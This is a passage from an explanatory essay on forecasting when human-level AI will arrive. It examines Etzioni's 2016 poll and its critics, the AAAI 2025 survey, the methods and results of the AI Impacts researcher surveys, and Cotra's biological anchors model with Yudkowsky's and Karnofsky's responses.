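Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that Bostrom's warnings had caused needless alarm. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with a long record of significant work. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field," and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016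 survey*, 80 fellows replied (41%):

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows together and wrote that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon."

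Etzioni's sample was better than Müller and Bostrom's for finding out what established AI researchers thought, but his question produced much less information. "More than 25 years" covers both 26 years and 500. Drawing on an interview with Etzioni, Carmichael (2016) reports in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* that many respondents would have chosen "several centuries from now" if the form had offered it. That may be true, but the percentages don't show how many. The median answer can only be placed somewhere after 2041.

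The form also had no question about probabilities, so a fellow who gave superintelligence a 40% chance by 2041 and one who gave it a 1% chance could both tick "more than 25 years."

Finally, the poll asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than AGI. A respondent could have expected AGI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2045. Müller and Bostrom had asked about this gap, and the median answer among the most cited authors was a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance within 30 years. Someone who held those views and gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 would almost certainly have told Etzioni "more than 25 years," so Etzioni's poll, which was meant to refute Bostrom's, got roughly the result one would have predicted from Bostrom's data.

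### The reply from Dafoe and Russell

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was a good example of the misreading, because he was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years" and also one of the best-known researchers warning about the risk. Dafoe was connected to the other side of the dispute as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

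Their main objection was that Etzioni's poll hadn't asked about danger. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be bad or extremely bad. This is direct evidence of concern, but only 29 of these authors replied, so more than half could be as few as 15 people.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that a distant date doesn't remove a risk. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change too. Bostrom's book did not depend on an early date, and he thought the experts in his own poll had put too little probability on late ones. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made this argument. It predicted that HLMI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that safety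 research should begin at once because the research would take several decades.

Their remaining argument concerned the people who answered "never." In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine," and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An eminent expert can therefore be badly wrong about what is impossible, but one case doesn't establish how often this happens, and some famous AI experts, such as Simon, were wrong in the other direction.

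Dafoe and Russell also overreached slightly when they suggested the headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable." Those respondents had said when they expected it, but may not have been certain it would come.

Etzioni's short, friendly answer was printed below the reply. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which his article had supplied. He wrote that "time will tell" on their remaining differences, and didn't respond to the objection that his data were about dates.

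The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Etzioni told Carmichael that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but objected to calling it urgent. Their real disagreement was about how long the preparation would take, which neither poll covered. If making AI safe takes five years of work, a danger 50 years away can wait, but if it takes 40, there is little time to spare.

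Etzioni expected a long wait because programs did well at narrow tasks but couldn't reason across a broad range of them. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and no entrant scored above 60% even on the multiple-choice part. In 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams. One piece of evidence for a forecast of "more than 25 years" was therefore gone within three years, though this doesn't refute the forecast.

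He later named warning signs that AGI was getting close. According to a forum summary, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, they included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test. One version uses Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. Language models now handle Winograd schemas well, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, though they still can't drive everywhere a person can.

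### The AAAI survey of 2025

In March 2025 AAAI published a long report on the future of AI research. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who also drew on a survey of 475 people (Smith 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). Etzioni and Russell were both on the panel.

In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means using more computing power and data to build larger versions of existing systems.

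This was a different population from the fellows polled in 2016. AAAI (2025) invited its whole community to take part, and about 20% of the respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body), so the 76% may be based on considerably fewer than 475 people. Those who chose a topic probably cared more about it than the rest.

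Press reports often described the finding too narrowly. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the question as being about scaling up large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The question's wording, "current AI approaches", is broader and vaguer. Respondents had to decide whether it included methods that were just coming into use, such as training language models by trial and error to reason at length before they answer.

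The question also didn't mention a date. One researcher might think AGI needs a new idea and that a well-funded, crowded field will find it within five years. Another might think scaling will be enough, but building the necessary power plants and chip factories will take 30 years. The first researcher would be counted in the 76%, despite expecting AGI much sooner than the second.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is an example of the first type. At Davos in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that language models were not a path to it (Fortune, 2026), yet he expects AGI fairly soon. An online commentary, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, objects that he lists several longstanding research problems without explaining why they should all be solved so quickly. It suggests forecasting each problem separately, which is a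 useful check. If five problems each have an 80% chance of being solved within ten years, and the chances are independent, the probability of solving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The probability would be higher if one discovery could solve several of them, but a forecaster using this method would have to state that assumption.

### What respondents thought was missing

Respondents who answered the questions on reasoning mostly wanted more symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules and logic to facts. About 62% thought that a system with human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, including 25% who put the minimum at three quarters or more. The other 38% said a quarter or less. About 77% rated combining learning with reasoning as very important. Among the smaller group who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that having a body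 is important for the future of AI research.

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel said current systems had trouble with long-term planning, could not keep learning after training, and lacked a structured memory of past events. It also said they were weak at understanding cause and effect and at dealing with the physical world.

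Rossi particularly emphasized reasoning. In an interview with Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, she pointed out that models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and still fail at simple arithmetic. She proposed having a symbolic program check whether a language model's answers make logical sense.

Mathematics has since become one of the things AI does best, and models have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. This weakens the case that human-level reasoning needs a mostly symbolic system, though some of that work uses symbolic software to check the proofs, much as Rossi proposed. It also counts against the 76%, but only if training models to reason was already a "current approach" when they answered. Success in mathematics doesn't resolve the complaints about memory, continual learning and the physical world, which concern other abilities.

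## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Nobody repeated the polls by Etzioni and by Müller and Bostrom, so they can't show whether researchers later changed their minds. The AI Impacts surveys are probably the best record of how a large group of researchers has revised its forecasts, and they also show how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question.

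### Four editions

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and invited about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of all three surveys, which are shown in the table. Each date is the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

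| Edition | Respondents | HLMI | Horizon | Revision | Full automation of labor | Horizon | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | – | 2136 | 120 years | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 1 year earlier | 2164 | 142 years | 28 years later |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 13 years earlier | 2116 | 93 years | 48 years earlier |

From 2016 to 2022 the HLMI date hardly moved, so the horizon shrank by about one year per year, as it would if researchers thought a fixed amount of work was getting done on schedule. In 2019, another team surveyed 296 researchers from the same two conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the newly contacted researchers put the 50% date at 2060, which fits this pattern.

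The date then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Inviting researchers from more venues doesn't explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original two.

A large revision after surprising news can be reasonable, but some of this one was probably overdue. The methods behind ChatGPT were not very new. OpenAI had published GPT-3, its direct ancestor, in 2020, and the people answering the survey in the summer of 2022 worked in the field.

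The dates for full automation of labor are harder to explain. They shifted later by 28 years during a period of rapid progress, then earlier by 48 years. Changes of this size suggest that respondents had no firm view about dates more than a century away.

The fourth edition went out in December 2024, and 1,580 researchers responded. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

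### How thousands of answers become one year

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a single date. Half see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate how many years it will take to reach each. The other half see three periods, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimate the probability that HLMI will exist by the end of each.

The analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points, to estimate the probability that person would have given for every other year. They use a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise toward 100%. Finally, they average all the curves year by year. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI by year t, the combined forecast is

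F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the median year is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%.

In the 2023 result, 50% is the average probability that respondents gave to HLMI existing by 2047, which doesn't mean that half of them expected it by that year. If three researchers gave probabilities of 95%, 45% and 10% for 2047, their average would be 50% and the group's median year would be 2047, although only one of them would think HLMI by then was more likely than not.

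Respondents disagreed a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Among those asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. Respondents seem not to have realized how much they disagreed. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% answered "a lot."

### What other methods would have given

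Tom Adamczewski tested how much the result depends on these choices in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He reanalyzed the 2023 answers, changing the curves, the averaging and the question.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. The fitting method often matched two of them without regard to the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points. This was clearly an improvement, but it hardly changed the combined forecast.

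The averaging matters more. Suppose a fourth researcher joins the three above and is certain that HLMI is more than a thousand years away. For the next thousand years the average can't exceed 75%, even if the other three all give a probability of 100%. A small minority can therefore push the later part of the combined forecast back by centuries. Adamczewski instead took the median probability for each year, which limits the influence of people with extreme views. He had very little confidence that this was better, and chose it mainly for convenience.

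He also considered averaging the odds geometrically, which gives more weight to very small probabilities. This method combines 10% and 1% into 3.2%, and 10% and 0.1% into 1.0%, while the ordinary averages are 5.5% and 5.05%. It fails on the survey data because in almost any year some of the fitted curves are practically 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the combined result zero.

Finally, he combined the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labor, reasoning that both questions are about when machines will be able to do everything people do.

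| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His run of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The stubborn minority's answers produce the 2843 date, which disappears when the middle respondent replaces the average. Including the question about occupations probably accounts for most of the difference between 2047 and 2073.

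The 2047 date is still the right one for HLMI as AI Impacts defined it. But a newspaper that reports 2047 as the year by which researchers expect machines to match people at everything is giving the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date had received far more coverage than the later one. He recommends reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a median.

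### Asking for years or for probabilities

The two ways of collecting the pairs produce different forecasts. In 2023, the median respondent asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing after 20 years. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance after 20 years and 50% after 40. After the analysts fitted and averaged the curves, the horizon was 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. AI Impacts assigned the two forms at random, so the difference must come from the wording.

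Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know which form of the question is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. People may treat the numbers in a question as a hint about what is normal, which could explain why the answers differ. Respondents given 10, 20 and 40 years may feel that their probabilities should climb gradually from low to high, and so reach 50% only near the end. Those given 10%, 50% and 90% can start from a date that feels right and put the others around it.

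Question wording shifted the forecast date by 17 years, more than the 13-year revision between 2022 and 2023. Wording doesn't explain that revision, because AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings in both years. Even the 2023 respondents who were asked for probabilities gave a combined date of about 2057, earlier than the combined 2060 date from all the 2022 respondents. But a ten-year difference between this survey and another poll could easily come from question wording.

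### Why would the last job take 69 years longer than the last task?

In all three editions, respondents predicted that full automation of labor would become feasible more than 60 years after HLMI, although it should be feasible no later than HLMI. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too.

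The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this gap the weirdest part of the exercise. He wondered whether respondents really expected to have AI that did everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations." Probably few did, because AI Impacts asked different people the two questions, 1,714 about HLMI and 774 about full automation. It chose the groups at random, so their views should have been about the same on average. The gap is best understood as another effect of wording, and a very large one.

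Grace, Stewart and colleagues list several possible causes, and other answers in the survey make it possible to test some of them.

The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the question about full automation didn't. People answering the second question may have been allowing for wars and other disasters, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference in their forecasts. On average, people asked for probabilities gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years and full automation 12.3%. If disruption were the only reason for the difference, the chance of avoiding it could be at most 12.3/34.7, or 35%. The average respondent would then have to see at least a 65% chance of a disaster big enough to stop AI research within 20 years, which very few people can have believed.

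The word "occupations" may also have made people think of physical work when "tasks" did not, but answers to another question suggest otherwise. AI Impacts asked the full-automation group to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. If physical work had been their main concern, they should have named jobs such as plumber and builder. Instead, they most often named jobs like their own, with 91 answers for computer and mathematical jobs and 77 for scientists. Health care, management, and a category for arts, entertainment and sports came next.

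Some respondents may have answered about adoption despite instructions to think about feasibility, which could explain part of the gap. But even a 40-year delay in adoption, as with electricity in some American factories, would leave 29 of the 69 years unexplained.

The remaining explanation is that the earlier questions may have affected the answer. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be especially hard to automate. People asked about HLMI went straight to "every task," which is easy to read as "tasks in general." This explanation fits the evidence best, but it hasn't been tested directly. AI Impacts could test it by asking one group about full automation without the questions about particular jobs.

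Another result suggests that the HLMI date is closer to what researchers believe. The survey asked how likely it was that machines would be vastly better than people in all professions within 30 years of HLMI, and the median answer was 60%. Thirty years after the HLMI date of 2047 is 2077, so this answer is hard to reconcile with an even chance that some occupation will still need a human in 2116.

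AI Impacts also asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own areas had covered since they started working in them. A researcher who has worked for five years and thinks the area has covered a fifth of the distance should expect the rest to take another 20. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year horizon for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This method assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

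### Who replies

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. The other 85% could have quite different views, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field.

In its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology (2025), AI Impacts describes what it did to limit the problem. It wrote to every author it could reach, offered payment (it mentions $50 each), and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress." About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. A reader in the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* pointed out that payment makes opinions less of a factor in who takes part, but may attract more academics and junior employees.

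AI Impacts also looked up details about people who hadn't replied. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. A more representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. For example, if half of the people contacted had studied in Asia, they would have made up 42% of respondents, and raising their share to 50% would make the date earlier by roughly 0.08 × 11 years, or less than one year.

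This check works only for things AI Impacts could look up, such as gender and education, so it can't show whether people who think the whole subject is silly deleted the email. Most of the *FAQ* deals with a different worry, that people afraid of AI are more likely to reply and so inflate the survey's estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts has a good answer, since respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk of 5%. That answer doesn't apply to the forecast dates, because a person can expect AGI soon without being afraid of it.

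### Does publishing in AI make someone a good forecaster?

AI researchers know what current systems can do and which problems have proved hard to solve, but they know less about investment, chip production and regulation, which also affect when AGI arrives. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting."

The respondents have also had little chance to learn from their forecasting mistakes. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so most had probably never made a ten-year forecast about it and seen how it turned out. The effects of wording also suggest that the respondents are weak forecasters, since a person who had worked out a date carefully should give about the same one on either form of the question.

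Other forecasters may still be less accurate than AI researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' short-term forecasts with events. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, but they did better than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on mostly geopolitical questions. Todd, a writer on AI who took part in one of the forecasting panels, judged that he had also underestimated the pace of progress.

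AI Impacts calls its results rough estimates. It argues that governments and companies already rely on some guess about the future, so they may as well know what a few thousand informed people think. This argument seems right, and the roughness of the estimates is a good reason to give the dates as a range.

### How the milestones have fared

The survey also asks about particular tasks, and many of these forecasts can now be checked. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build, in less than a year, a system that does it. In the 2023 edition, each task received about 250 answers, and respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

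| Task | Edition | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Late |
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Done by 2026 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Open |
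| Write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | Not scored here |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2023 | 2045 | At least 19 years early |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 24 years early |

The 2016 forecasts in the table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey's first edition. They were reasonable overall, with errors in both directions. The late milestone involves a robot, and the early one involves only text.

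Later respondents seemed to think the 2016 group had been too optimistic. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks across the editions and found that the newer ones were later for 15. Part of this may be an artifact, because AI Impacts kept every task in the questionnaire, whether or not AI could already do it, and asked how many years remained. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, but a respondent in 2023 who was asked about winning the World Series of Poker could not answer "four years ago." The forecast date for a task like this can only move later from one edition to the next.

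Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for the average task moved one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Most of the tasks were already expected in less than ten years, so those forecasts could not have moved as far.

### The mathematics forecast

The survey's largest known forecasting error is on the task of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, offering a million dollars for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the 2023 survey. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years for this task, longer than for any other on the list.

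According to Todd, the median estimate in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. If this figure was calculated in the same way as the earlier one, the median moved about four years later in 14 months.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In November a proof made with AI settled another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as their example of a problem that needs insight.

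Counting to the Riemann proof, the wait that respondents had put at 30 years took 23 months. A median of 30 years doesn't rule out an early success, so it is worth asking how surprising this was. Someone who thought the chance was the same every year would have given a probability of

1 − 2^(−1.92/30) ≈ 4%

to a solution within that time. Events with a 4% probability do happen, and one of them wouldn't discredit a forecaster. But the miss was part of a wider one. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, while the 2023 respondents had thought that even a theorem good enough for a top journal was 22 years away.

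Todd made a similar mistake when he gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, which AI was already learning to solve, and problems that need a new idea. Many of the survey's respondents may have reasoned the same way.

HLMI arrives only when machines have learned the last task, so early success at one task is little evidence that the HLMI date is also decades too late. The miss does show that respondents had the order wrong. In 2023 they expected a machine to wire a house ten years before one solved a Millennium problem, but AI now does research mathematics and still can't do an electrician's job. If house wiring takes until 2040, HLMI can't come sooner. Both could come earlier if the systems that solved the mathematics also turn out to be good at designing robots.

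## Ajeya Cotra's estimate from the computing power of the brain

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a long draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). She showed every step behind her forecast, whereas respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave dates without showing how they reached them. The report estimated when somebody would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI model. Her median was about 2050, then 30 years away.

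The model's output was 2052, which Cotra rounded to avoid suggesting too much precision. According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gave about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra focused on computation partly because many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old but started to work well only once researchers had more computing power. When she released the report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her numbers as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the graphs on social media.

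### How much computation would training take?

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible with a certain amount of computation. Her central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ additions or multiplications (called FLOP) a second. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as many, because those methods seemed cruder than the brain's.

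She then estimated how many parameters the model would have. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they roughly correspond to the brain's synapses. In most neural networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs, and a network that keeps up with human speech and reactions would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. This implies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centered her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

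Larger networks need more training examples. Experiments with language models suggested to her that a network of this size would need about 10¹³.

The last input was the "effective horizon length", which has nothing to do with the horizon of a forecast. It is roughly the amount of experience a model needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out in about a second, while one that learns to run research projects might have to wait years. If F is the number of operations per second, H the horizon length in seconds, P the number of parameters, and K and α constants estimated from experiments, then

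training computation = F × H × KP^α,

where KP^α is the number of examples. The central values give 10¹⁶ × H × 10¹³, or H × 10²⁹. Cotra combined whole ranges of values instead of central ones, which is probably why her results are about ten times higher, at H × 10³⁰. For a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, that makes 3 × 10³⁴ operations.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. In favor of short horizons, she argued that a model could learn to handle customer service calls mostly by predicting what a good representative would say next. But a transformative model might also need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution may have shaped that ability by selecting over whole generations, so training might need equally slow feedback. She therefore calculated three versions, with short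 horizons (up to about 17 minutes), medium ones (up to 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years).

She added three other biological comparisons, or "anchors":

- **A human lifetime.** A brain does about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, since human designs are usually less efficient than nature's and the lower figure implied that the largest models of the time should already have been close to transformative.
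- **Evolution.** This counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm on average.
- **The genome.** The model runs on as much computation as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Its horizon is long, because a genome gets feedback once in a generation.

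The requirement falls as researchers find better algorithms. Cotra assumed a rate for each anchor and a limit on the total improvement.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000 times |
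| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000 times |

Cotra gave the medium-horizon network the largest weight, 30%. She gave the short and long versions a combined 35%, evolution and the genome 10% each, and the human lifetime 5%. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

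### From computation to a date

Cotra forecast the computation available for a training run by multiplying spending by the computation each dollar buys. She expected the most expensive run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ operations. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a ceiling she based on projects like Apollo. Computation per dollar would double every two and a half years.

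If C(t) is the computation affordable in year t, Rᵢ(t) the requirement under anchor i, and wᵢ the weight of that anchor, the chance of arrival by year t is

w₁ × P(R₁(t) ≤ C(t)) + … + w₆ × P(R₆(t) ≤ C(t)).

The medium-horizon anchor makes a good example. Affordable computation grows by 2^(1/2 + 1/2.5), or about 1.87 times a year, and the requirement halves every two years from 2020. Ignoring the limit on algorithms for now, the two lines cross when

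4 × 10²⁶ × 2^(0.9(t − 2025)) = 3 × 10³⁴ / 2^((t − 2020)/2),

which gives t ≈ 2042. There is then a 50% chance that the money is sufficient, if this anchor is the right one. If algorithms improve twice as fast, so that the requirement halves every year, the date moves to 2036.

With the limit, however, doubling the speed of progress doesn't change the date. The requirement can't fall below 3 × 10³¹, which it reaches in 2040 at Cotra's rate and in 2030 at the doubled rate, but affordable computation doesn't reach that level until about 2044 in either case. (Cotra's curves flatten gradually, so her spreadsheet would show a small shift.) The limits therefore mattered about as much as the rates, though they have received much less attention.

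The same arithmetic roughly explains the 47% for 2050. By then about 2 × 10³² operations would be affordable, more than the central requirement for four of the six anchors. Those four have around 60% of the weight, but each covers a wide range of possible requirements, so the total probability is lower than 60%.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, criticized the whole method in December 2021. He argued that the brain's use of a resource can't be used to predict how much an AI will use, because engineers won't build AI the way evolution built brains. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted the date of AGI by asking when computers would have 20 watts of power. He also noted that a date 30 years away fit "Platt's law", an old joke that AI forecasts always put AGI 30 years in the future.

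The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). He was most persuaded by Yudkowsky's argument about biology and his argument about changes of method. The latter was that Cotra had modeled algorithms as improving smoothly, but AI has sometimes advanced by switching to a new approach, and no trend line shows when that will happen next. Yudkowsky concluded that AGI would probably come sooner than Cotra expected, since a new approach could greatly reduce the computing power needed.

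His precedent was Hans Moravec, who also compared computers with the brain in 1988 and was about right on the hardware. Cotra's defenders could answer that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain-sized program but left out the far larger amount needed to train one. That is a good answer, but Moravec could not have given it in 1988, and Cotra's model might have a similar unnoticed gap.

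Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy with a colleague, replied later that month. He thought most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra hadn't made, such as that AI would really be built by training one enormous model with 2020 methods. In his view, Cotra's model was better for setting bounds than for picking a year. On his blog Cold Takes, he pointed out that in the span of about a century, computers would go from being too weak to run a brain-sized model to having enough power for even very conservative estimates of what training needs. He thought it would be strange to be confident that nothing transformative would happen in that time. He also conceded that people with other reasons to expect AI soon needn't change their minds because of Cotra's report.

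Yudkowsky was not satisfied, because he thought a long report full of alternative calculations would make readers trust the number more, whatever caveats came with it.

In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra wrote that her model probably gives too high a chance for the next few years, because data, testing and regulation also take time, and too low a chance for the distant future, when somebody will probably have found a different route. She was willing to use it as a rough guide for dates 10 to 50 years away.

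In the medium-horizon example, the gap between the computation needed and the computation affordable halves 1.4 times a year while all three trends continue. An error of a factor k in the requirement therefore moves the date by log₂ k / 1.4 years. If the brain comparison is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date is off by only seven years. But the anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, and an error of a factor of ten billion would move the date by 24 years. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against the choice of anchors, but much weaker against details such as how many operations a synapse is worth.

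A related problem is that the model can produce very different dates depending on its inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, considered Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared it to a climate model. When he put in his own values, he got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people don't admit that the intuition comes first if the method can give 2030 as easily as 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

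Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a test of Cotra's model using superforecasters' estimates of spending, prices and algorithmic progress. With Cotra's computing requirements unchanged, these inputs gave about a 20% chance by 2050, less than half of her figure. The model is useful for identifying what two forecasters disagree about, but the reliability of its date depends on the inputs.

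### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, which cut her horizon from 30 years to 18. Two years earlier, she had considered 2040 the earliest plausible median.

Her probability for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. Under Carlsmith's 1/x rule, in 2020 she should have given a rise this large no more than a 43% chance. A change of this size is therefore not by itself a sign of bad forecasting.

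Sarma and colleagues attribute the revision to faster progress in algorithms and scaling, but Cotra put other reasons first. The most important was that she now set a lower threshold. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could quickly develop the remaining capabilities. If human researchers would need another ten years to build an AI scientist, a tenfold speedup would reduce that to one year.

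This also made short horizons more plausible. An AI that writes and tests code gets quick feedback, and may not need the human ability to master new skills efficiently. Cotra no longer thought that the first transformative models would need this ability, though she had seen little evidence that training it would take less computation than she had thought. She gave substantial weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to about the size of the brain, with a horizon of one second.

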